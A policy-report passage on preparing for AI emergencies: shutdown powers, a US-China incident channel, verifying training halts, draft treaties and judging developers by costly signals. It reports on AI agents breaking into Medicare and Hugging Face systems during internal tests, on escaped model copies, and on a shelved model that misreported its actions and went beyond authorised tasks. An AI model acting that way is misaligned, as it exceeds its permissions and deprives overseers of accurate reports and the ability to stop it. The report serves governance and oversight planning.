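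The president's main emergency economic law is similarly limited, to threats that come largely from outside the country. A 1934 law lets the president close wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of war, but nobody has tested whether that covers a data centre. The Defense Production Act is meant for getting things made, so using it to switch something off would invite a lawsuit.

Courts may be more useful against copies of a model that have escaped. In April 2021 the FBI obtained warrants to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. Prosecutors could prepare a similar warrant application for an escaped model, leaving the names and addresses blank. They would need an engineer to explain how to recognise a copy and delete it without destroying a customer's other files.

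The EU has the clearest power over models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require changes or a recall. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. These powers suit an investigation that lasts weeks. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have little authority over an unreleased model in California, even one that was attacking European computers. Policing and national security remain mainly the responsibility of the 27 member states.

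British ministers have the broadest emergency power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations that ban activities or seize property if an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law would be too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government did not use this power even for COVID-19 and passed a new law instead. In a bill introduced in November 2025, ministers also sought a standing power to direct large data centres on national security grounds.

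Chatham House recommends that governments write contingency powers for AI crises in advance. These would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict operations and open international channels, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. Chatham House wants the powers to start automatically under defined conditions. Many alarms are likely to be false, so it would be safer if the automatic trigger only summoned the responsible officials and required the developer to preserve its records. A named person could then decide within hours whether to order a shutdown.

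The order also has to be physically possible to carry out. Chatham House asks developers to build "circuit breakers", which block certain dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut down or suspend a whole system. A developer's switch would not stop copies running on someone else's machines, so cloud companies need one too. They also need a rule about which customers they may cut off, because hospitals may be renting computers in the same building.

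### Warning other governments

If an AI model attacks computers in another country, the attack can look like an act by the country the model came from. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if an AI agent entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. A warning from the country the model came from might help, particularly if it arrived before the other country discovered the intrusion.

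The United States and China have been trying to set up a channel for such warnings since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a large American delegation went to Switzerland for talks in 2024, but the Chinese side considered runaway AI an academic worry and preferred to discuss export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In November 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

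Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that, before a summit in September, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The American version uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence".

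As of early December, the United States and China seem to have done little more than agree to build the channel. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but neither appears to have announced a result. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) says that Trump and Xi Jinping are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

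The governments have not said who will answer the calls or published a definition of an "incident", and specialists disagree about what would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would probably have qualified under Triolo's test but not under Chan's.

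Triolo adds that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise an American official could have a working line to Beijing but no information to share, because the developer was still checking the facts. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, similarly says the governments still need to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

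Another difficulty is that the choice of officials ties the dialogue to trade relations. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) explains that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue within the two countries' trade talks. Their involvement gives it senior attention, but a trade dispute could interrupt it, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Political channels have failed before when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

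Regular use would make silence less likely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour, and technicians on an AI line could do the same. They could also practise with a short form that records which systems the agent reached, whether anyone intended it to, how to recognise its traffic, and what its developer has done to stop it. The form should leave out how the agent broke in until the victim has repaired the flaw, because a rival's intelligence service will read it too.

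Allies would also need a warning. Chatham House suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could send joint teams of technical experts, starting with countries that already share intelligence.

Unofficial talks between experts, often called Track II dialogues, may have helped the governments get this far. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a central participant in one dialogue for its account of the November agenda, but does not identify any proposal that came from that dialogue. The Brookings Institution and Beijing's Tsinghua University began such talks on AI and national security in 2019, five years before the nuclear understanding. In March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI, including that it should not copy or improve itself without human approval.

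These talks show that experts from the two countries can agree, which has some value after the failure in Switzerland, but not that the experts changed an official position. Evidence of that would be a dated proposal from a dialogue that later appeared in a government text, preferably along with a negotiator who could say where the text came from. Such evidence may exist without being public, because the talks are private and officials like to take the credit.

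### Checking that everyone has stopped

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The only detailed account comes from Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program approved the launch.

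A halt to training large models is easier to verify because training needs a large number of chips in one place or a few connected places. There are several ways to monitor these chips.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in December 2026 | What takes years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Whether a large data centre exists and is running | Usable now for big sites | Finding smaller or hidden sites |
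| Chip registers and location checks | Where the chips are | Partial, with optional software for some new chips | Counting chips already sold and replacing old ones |
| Inspections | What machines, logs and staff reveal at one site | Possible within weeks if the host agrees | Training inspectors and agreeing on how to protect secrets |
| Secure workload checks | What a group of chips has been computing | Research prototypes | Building hardware that both sides trust |
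| Chips that cannot train frontier models | That new chips are of little use for breaking a halt | A proposal, though chips for single models exist | Redesigning, manufacturing and phasing out the old stock |

Electricity use is a good measure of a data center's size. If each advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. But an inspector cannot tell from the meter whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

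Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia had built optional location software by the end of 2025. But a few months earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over fears that its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. China is unlikely to accept monitoring that only an American company can switch on and inspect.

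Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is breaking the rules and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ,

assuming that each check reliably exposes a violation. If 1 percent of the chips are cheating, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding one. If 0.1 percent are cheating, inspectors need about 3,000. The formula says nothing about chips missing from the register, which inspectors have no chance of selecting. A complete count is therefore more valuable than a larger team, and it is hard to make after companies have already sold millions of chips.

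Secure workload checks are meant to show what a chip did without revealing the developer's secrets. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described a scheme that works roughly as follows.

1. During training, the chips regularly save the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and give the inspector a short digital fingerprint of each saved version.
2. The inspector later picks one stretch of training at random.
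3. A computer that both sides trust repeats that stretch from the saved weights and the data the developer says it used.
4. If the result matches the next fingerprint, the developer's account of that stretch is probably true. The inspector learns only whether it matched.

This confirms that the declared work took place. To rule out undeclared work, the developer would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so results may not match exactly even when the developer is honest. The developer also fears that the trusted computer will leak the weights, while the inspector fears that the developer has rigged it. Each would want to spend a long time trying to break the design before relying on it. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. A secure check might eventually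 overcome that objection, but not during a crisis.

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved models. They think the pause could last a decade or more, partly because the supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it depends on one German firm for their mirrors. A country that wanted to secretly train a model well beyond today's would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pretend the whole time that the chips were doing other work.

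This summary comes from the same group as the full report and is open about the scheme's difficulties. Countries already own large stocks of chips, which someone would have to count, and better training methods will gradually reduce the number someone would need to cheat. Stopping production also would not shut down the chips already running, so the scheme could help to maintain a halt but not to start one.

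In the first weeks of an emergency, governments would have to rely on crude checks, so they could choose terms that such checks can verify. It is much easier to confirm that a whole data centre is off than that it has stopped one kind of work. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour per chip, switching off 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $67 million in lost computing time. That might be acceptable for a short halt while inspectors travel to the site. Over a year it would become very expensive, and the site's customers would need somewhere else to go. Officials could work out now which sites mostly do training, so that they know which ones they could switch off with less disruption to customers.

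### Treaty texts written in advance

Chatham House wants governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements that they could adopt quickly after an AI crisis. It says a useful agreement needs a fixed core, meaning that states have already aligned on the main obligations, the language and the general approach to enforcement. The rest should come in modules that governments can select and amend to suit the crisis, and existing bodies should be able to monitor and enforce the agreement. Crossing an agreed red line would activate particular parts of it. For example, evidence of AI helping to design a biological weapon would start a procedure for reporting the threat.

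The obvious objection is that states will not accept terms drafted before they know where their interests lie. A country that expects to lead in AI has little reason to accept a limit on training, and one that is behind will suspect the limit is meant to keep it there. Chatham House itself describes binding coordination as close to impossible at present because the United States and China both put national advantage first. If that is right, the two countries are unlikely to meet Chatham House's first condition, which is that they align on the main obligations of a treaty. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

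Chatham House proposes separating agreement on a text from the decision to bring it into force. Diplomats could settle the wording without committing their governments. This makes drafting easier, but it leaves the hardest arguments, about enforcement, costs and sovereignty, unresolved when the crisis comes. Governments that expect to use a draft one day will also bargain over it almost as hard as over a real treaty.

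The objection is weaker for duties that could help or burden either side. Neither the US nor the Chinese government knows whether the next runaway agent will be American or Chinese. Each would have to send some warnings and would want to receive others, so each can accept a duty to notify without predicting who will win the AI race.

Nuclear safety provides a close precedent. In 1984 and 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on what countries should report after a radioactive release that crosses borders. Governments had shown little interest in making them binding. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Negotiators used the guidelines to draft two treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance,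 which the agency's members adopted on 26 September, five months after the accident.

Even after Chernobyl, governments protected the interests they already knew about. The notification treaty requires countries to report accidents at civilian and military reactors but lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI version would probably contain a similar exception for military systems, so drafters might as well plan for it. Chernobyl is only one case, though, and its fallout was much harder to deny than an intrusion recorded mainly in a company's logs.

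With red lines, too, countries could probably agree that a model copying itself onto foreign computers is unacceptable, but they would find it harder to agree on who decides that this has happened, especially if the penalty is a long halt for one country's leading company. A red line that triggers a phone call and a technical briefing is therefore more likely to survive a disputed case than one that triggers a shutdown.

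Drafting could therefore start with a text on notification, which could be ready within months and would include a definition of an incident, a deadline, a form and a list of contacts. Rules for short emergency halts could follow, based on checks that inspectors can already make. A permanent limit on training would come last. It would depend on verification that does not yet exist and on interests that are still changing, so its drafters should expect to rewrite it. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the lawyer Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would be useful even if neither government ever used the emergency line.

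## What a developer's conduct reveals about how it will act under pressure

In the first weeks of an emergency halt, inspectors could confirm that a company's data centre was off, but not that the company had told them everything it knew. Rivals and officials would have to rely partly on their opinion of the company. That opinion would be more reliable if they formed it beforehand and were clear about what they were judging.

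### What acting responsibly means

A developer acts responsibly under pressure if it does three things:

1. It accepts a real cost to reduce a risk to other people.
2. It tells the truth about its failures, including those that nobody outside has noticed.
3. It keeps its commitments even when its rivals do not make or keep similar ones.

Someone with the right records could test each of these. They would test the first by estimating how much revenue or time the company lost compared with its earlier plans. They would test the second by counting the days between discovering a failure and disclosing it, and by checking whether later evidence contradicted the company's account. OpenAI did tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which the victim had not noticed, but it took 29 days. They would test the third by comparing the text of a promise with what the company did once the promise became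 expensive to keep.

The definition excludes results, since a careless company may be lucky. It also excludes whether a promise was wise, because a rival deciding whether to pause needs to know if the other side will keep its promise, whatever the reason. A developer that drops a foolish commitment may therefore fail the third test even if it was right to drop it.

A company that fails these tests may have lacked the will, the competence or the freedom to pass them. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the Medicare breach, which reveals more about its monitoring than its will. Freedom depends on investors who can withhold money, rivals who can take customers, and governments. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a directive of 5 June told American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the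 government uses their technology. CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that Anthropic was already in a legal battle with the Pentagon and that defence contractors had begun moving to other suppliers. A developer that gave up such limits after watching this might still want to keep them but be less free to do so.

Outside pressure can also make a company look more cautious than it is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a limited group of customers. Chatham House notes that OpenAI reportedly did so at the government's request. If so, the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without such a request.

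### Tying hands and sinking costs

Any developer can say that it cares about safety, just as any government can claim to be peaceful or determined. To judge governments' claims, political scientists look for costly signals, which are actions that an actor would be less likely to take if it did not mean what it says. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that they will suffer at home for breaking, or they can sink costs by immediately spending money they cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops.

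A leader who ties their hands with a public promise loses nothing if they keep it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although this also creates a greater risk of war. An honest AI developer similarly loses little by making a public pledge, but the pledge is informative only if somebody will punish the company for breaking it. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, and Fearon regarded it as a puzzle that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

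Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs. The CSET report *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied all four to AI. The examples below are based on CSET's, and the last column gives ways a developer with bad intentions might get around each signal.

| Kind of signal | When the developer pays | Example | How a reckless developer could fake it |
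|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models | Promise now and accept the criticism later |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | A large facility for testing models | Build it and ignore the results |
| Installment costs | In the future, over a long period | Continuing checks on how its data centres use AI chips | Stop cooperating once it is ahead |
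| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset the cost | Research into models that people can interpret more easily | Use the research only to improve products |

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. This is encouraging for developers that cannot send high-cost signals, although people in an experiment do not have to judge signals shaped by a company's public relations staff.

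To judge how much a developer sacrificed, we have to subtract what it gained. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page account of the model and offered it to selected technology partners for defensive work. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it gained publicity, goodwill and closer ties with important customers, and avoided blame for any attacks a public release might have enabled. It may well have lost more than it gained, but an outsider cannot tell how much more.

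### How much an observer should learn from a signal

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer starts with even odds, a probability of 0.5, that a developer is responsible. Let a be the chance that a responsible developer would take some action, and b the chance that any other developer would. After seeing the action, the probability that the developer is responsible becomes

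0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5b) = a / (a + b).

Assume that half of developers are responsible. If 90 percent of responsible developers publish a safety pledge, but so do 60 percent of the others, a pledge raises the probability that a developer is responsible from 0.5 to 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. If 60 percent of responsible developers would make a certain sacrifice, compared with 10 percent of the others, making it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why the sacrifice is stronger evidence than the pledge, even though fewer responsible developers make it.

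| Evidence | Responsible developers who do it | Other developers who do it | Probability if the developer does it | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published pledge | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Costly act | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The last column shows that, with these numbers, a missing pledge lowers the probability much further than a published one raises it. Once nearly every serious developer has a safety framework, observers learn little from another one but should be worried by a company that refuses to write any.

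If a developer makes the pledge and also takes the costly act, the probability rises to 0.9, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. Often they won't be, since one communications team may plan both. Counting twenty safety announcements from the same company as independent evidence would make almost any company look trustworthy.

It is hard to estimate a and b. There are only a few frontier developers, and nobody has established which ones are responsible, because crises severe enough to reveal this have been rare. Companies announce some of the models they hold back but seldom disclose that a model they released was doubtful, so the public record overrepresents restraint. The result also depends heavily on the estimates. If 30 percent of other developers would take the costly action, instead of 10 percent, taking it raises the probability only to 0.67.

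An observer can make the problem more manageable by directly estimating b, the probability that a company interested only in profit would have done the same thing at the same moment. Someone who knows the developer's customers, funding and legal position can at least argue about that probability with evidence.

### Why conduct in calm times may not carry over

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two difficulties that also apply, more loosely, to companies.

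One difficulty is the power shift problem. How a country behaves while others can restrain it may reveal little about how it will behave once they cannot, and a sacrifice that seems large today may look trivial next to what it stands to gain. A developer might give up $1 billion in sales to earn a reputation for caution, then exploit that reputation once it has a model that could dominate the industry. An ambitious company with enough patience would send the same costly signals as an honest one.

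The type shift problem is that intentions change. New people take over, or the same people come to want different things. In a well-known example from another industry, Johnson & Johnson's conduct in 1982 would have misled anyone who used it to predict what the company did in 2009. In 1982, after someone put cyanide in capsules of its painkiller Tylenol, the company recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million. In 2009, the subsidiary that made Tylenol had contractors quietly buy up a defective batch of another painkiller, Motrin, from shops instead of announcing a recall.

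A small extension of the earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose a costly act has raised the probability that a developer is responsible to 0.86. By the time of the crisis, a responsible developer has a 70 percent chance of still being responsible, and any other has a 10 percent chance of having reformed. The probability falls to

0.86 × 0.7 + 0.14 × 0.1 ≈ 0.61.

If the developer also has an 80 percent chance of recognising the danger in time, and a 70 percent chance of being free to act on what it finds, the chance that it both wants to act responsibly and can do so is about 34 percent. Strong evidence of good intentions may therefore still leave a bad outcome more likely than a good one. Observers can reduce the problem by giving more weight to recent conduct and to decisions made under pressure similar to the kind they are worried about. Three episodes involved pressure fairly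 close to that kind.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the company's commercial arm and owed its duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave almost no details.

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because the company was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave.

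OpenAI later hired a law firm to investigate Altman's dismissal and published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the board dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, a former director, gave a different account that May, saying that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misled it about the company's safety processes. OpenAI did not publish the full investigation, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

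CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on costly signals that Toner co-wrote, played a small part in the quarrel. It praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its Claude model and was less complimentary about OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Altman reportedly objected that a director's criticism could harm the company. That is some evidence of how OpenAI's leadership responded to criticism, though many chief executives would dislike seeing a director praise a competitor in print.

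The episode is poor evidence about what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model, because on the company's account no such decision was at stake. It is much better evidence about the board's freedom to act. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lost because the staff and the main investor could take the business elsewhere. Some employees might have supported the directors if they had published specific evidence on the first day, so the result does not prove that every such board would fail. But a board that wanted to stop a profitable model would need to prepare its case and build relations with employees before acting.

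### Anthropic's pause pledge in February 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic pledged in the policy to pause training or delay release if it could not put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omitted this pledge.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the policy's thresholds. For instance, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence agencies, might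 be impossible for one company to achieve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Futurism).

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and gave another reason in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the temptation. If he is right, a binding pledge can make a developer less truthful. A pledge that helps a developer pass the third test of responsible conduct may therefore make it harder to pass the second, particularly when the company judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

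The policy had always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version let it do so if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky therefore argues that Anthropic never truly bound itself, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it had.

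Critics reply that the impression was deliberate. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critics argue that the pledge helped Anthropic recruit staff and win goodwill from people worried about AI, and that the company kept those benefits after dropping it. Mowshowitz still thought announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later.

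This failed the third test fairly clearly, since Anthropic's main reason was that its rivals had not made the same commitment. Anthropic did better on the second test, because it explained the change before the pledge forced it to stop anything. But Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so for much of that time outsiders were relying on a promise that a senior figure in charge of the policy already thought was a mistake.

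It is less clear how much the episode should lower anyone's opinion of Anthropic in particular. A responsible developer that found its pledge unworkable might also have dropped it. If half of responsible developers and 70 percent of others would have done so, someone who was 50 percent confident that Anthropic is responsible should now be about 42 percent confident. The episode should probably do more to lower confidence in any pledge that a company can rewrite by itself. Anthropic has also shown restraint without the pledge, by withholding Mythos and delaying the training of its next flagship model.

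The replacement policy weakens the company's commitments but makes more of its reasoning public. According to Slashdot's summary of the *Time* report, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and says it will delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

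### The model OpenAI shelved in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

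*Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, reporter.gr's summary of the original Wall Street Journal story, says that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up, but worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, where it usually likes to present something new.

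The company therefore gave something up, but a firm interested only in profit might have done the same. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or does things they have not authorised. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had advertised the previous model as the company's most aligned. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, that model never went beyond its authorised target, while an older one without its usual safeguards did so 48 percent of the time. Releasing a successor that was worse in this respect would have been embarrassing, especially with officials already investigating the summer's break-ins.

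The setback was also short-lived. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If 60 percent of responsible developers and 40 percent of others would have shelved GPT-6.1 in these circumstances, the decision raises the probability that OpenAI is responsible from 50 to 60 percent, no more than the published pledge did in the earlier example.

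Jain's explanation also makes shelving the product weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop using a model that its own researchers find valuable. She said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare both happened during internal tests, before any release.

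GPT-6.1's replacement offers a better test of OpenAI's conduct. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach its "high" risk level for speeding up AI development, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. If OpenAI published Astra's and Sol's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, outsiders could see whether it had fixed the problem or lowered its standard for passing.

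### Structure, leaders and staff as predictors

Since public acts are ambiguous, an observer might look instead at how a company makes decisions. Legal structure is the easiest part to see. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members hold no shares can choose a majority of its board.

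The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public good against profit, but does not require them to put it first, and in general only shareholders can sue if they neglect it. As Anthropic described its trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. These structures therefore protect directors who already want to be cautious, but do not make anyone else want to be. Anthropic's board unanimously approved removing the pause pledge, which could mean that the structure failed or that the directors sincerely agreed. The pressure may grow, because in November 2026 Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, who may care less about its mission than its founders do.

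Leaders' past decisions are more informative if the leaders themselves lost something by them. Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that this has sometimes happened, but adds that at other times the company chose differently or was forced into its decision. A list of dated decisions, with an estimate of what Anthropic gave up in each, would be more persuasive than the general claim. Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out, which questions his competence as much as his sincerity.

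Employees can push a company toward caution or away from it, because they are hard to replace. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies often then become more interested in the practice. But in 2023 OpenAI's employees used the same power to defeat the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Staff who hold valuable shares have much the same interests as investors, so an observer should ask what employees stand to lose as well as what they believe.

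Silence from a developer's employees is mildly reassuring if they can report problems safely, but it means very little if speaking out could cost them a fortune. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it, and Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who finds a problem may have to rely on the company's internal channel.

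According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gives employees with regular clearance its unredacted risk reports and lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously. This makes a misleading public version riskier for the company, because many employees could notice the difference. Such arrangements are among the more useful predictors because they are easy to check and would hinder a developer that planned to hide things. Published ratings of developers also count some of these arrangements.

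### Do incentives matter more than character?

Many people who study the problem think this attention to character is misplaced. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Clark argued that safe AI should be in companies' economic interest even if their staff sincerely want to be careful, because safety is less likely when it conflicts with that interest. In one of their examples, electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so nobody needed to know which of them cared about lead poisoning. Amodei himself, in the essay Mowshowitz discusses, wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

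The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) suggests several ways to change the incentives. Legislators could settle in advance who is liable when AI causes harm, require companies to tell the government about serious risks from models they use internally, and encourage a market for AI insurance. Governments could also favour safe products when they buy AI. Government purchasing can also have the opposite effect, as it did when the American directive of June 2026 penalised companies for limiting the government's use of their models.

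The three episodes mostly support this view. Staff and investors overruled OpenAI's board, competition was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, and OpenAI shelved a model that customers might not have liked. Incentives are also easier to observe than motives, and a legislature can change incentives.

But incentives do not explain everything, since developers with similar investors and customers still make different choices. Somebody also has to interpret a rule when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's staff did with their biological tests. Character matters more when there is little time. If a model escapes, an executive may have an hour to decide whether to tell the government, and a court may not settle who was liable for years. The law can influence the executive's decision only if the executive expects someone to find out about the escape.

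How people should prepare for a crisis depends on how much time they have. A legislator with two years should work mainly on liability, disclosure and protection for employees. An official who may have to call three companies next month cannot change their incentives by then, and would do better to find out who can stop a model at each company, what that person would lose by stopping it, and how quickly the company reported its last failure.

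## What scorecards, audits and outside evaluators can show

Several organisations now publish ratings of AI developers on safety or openness. These would be convenient for an official who may have to call three companies next month and has little time to study each one's history. But most of the evidence behind the ratings comes from the developers themselves, which limits what even a careful rating can show.

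### The first surveys of AI projects

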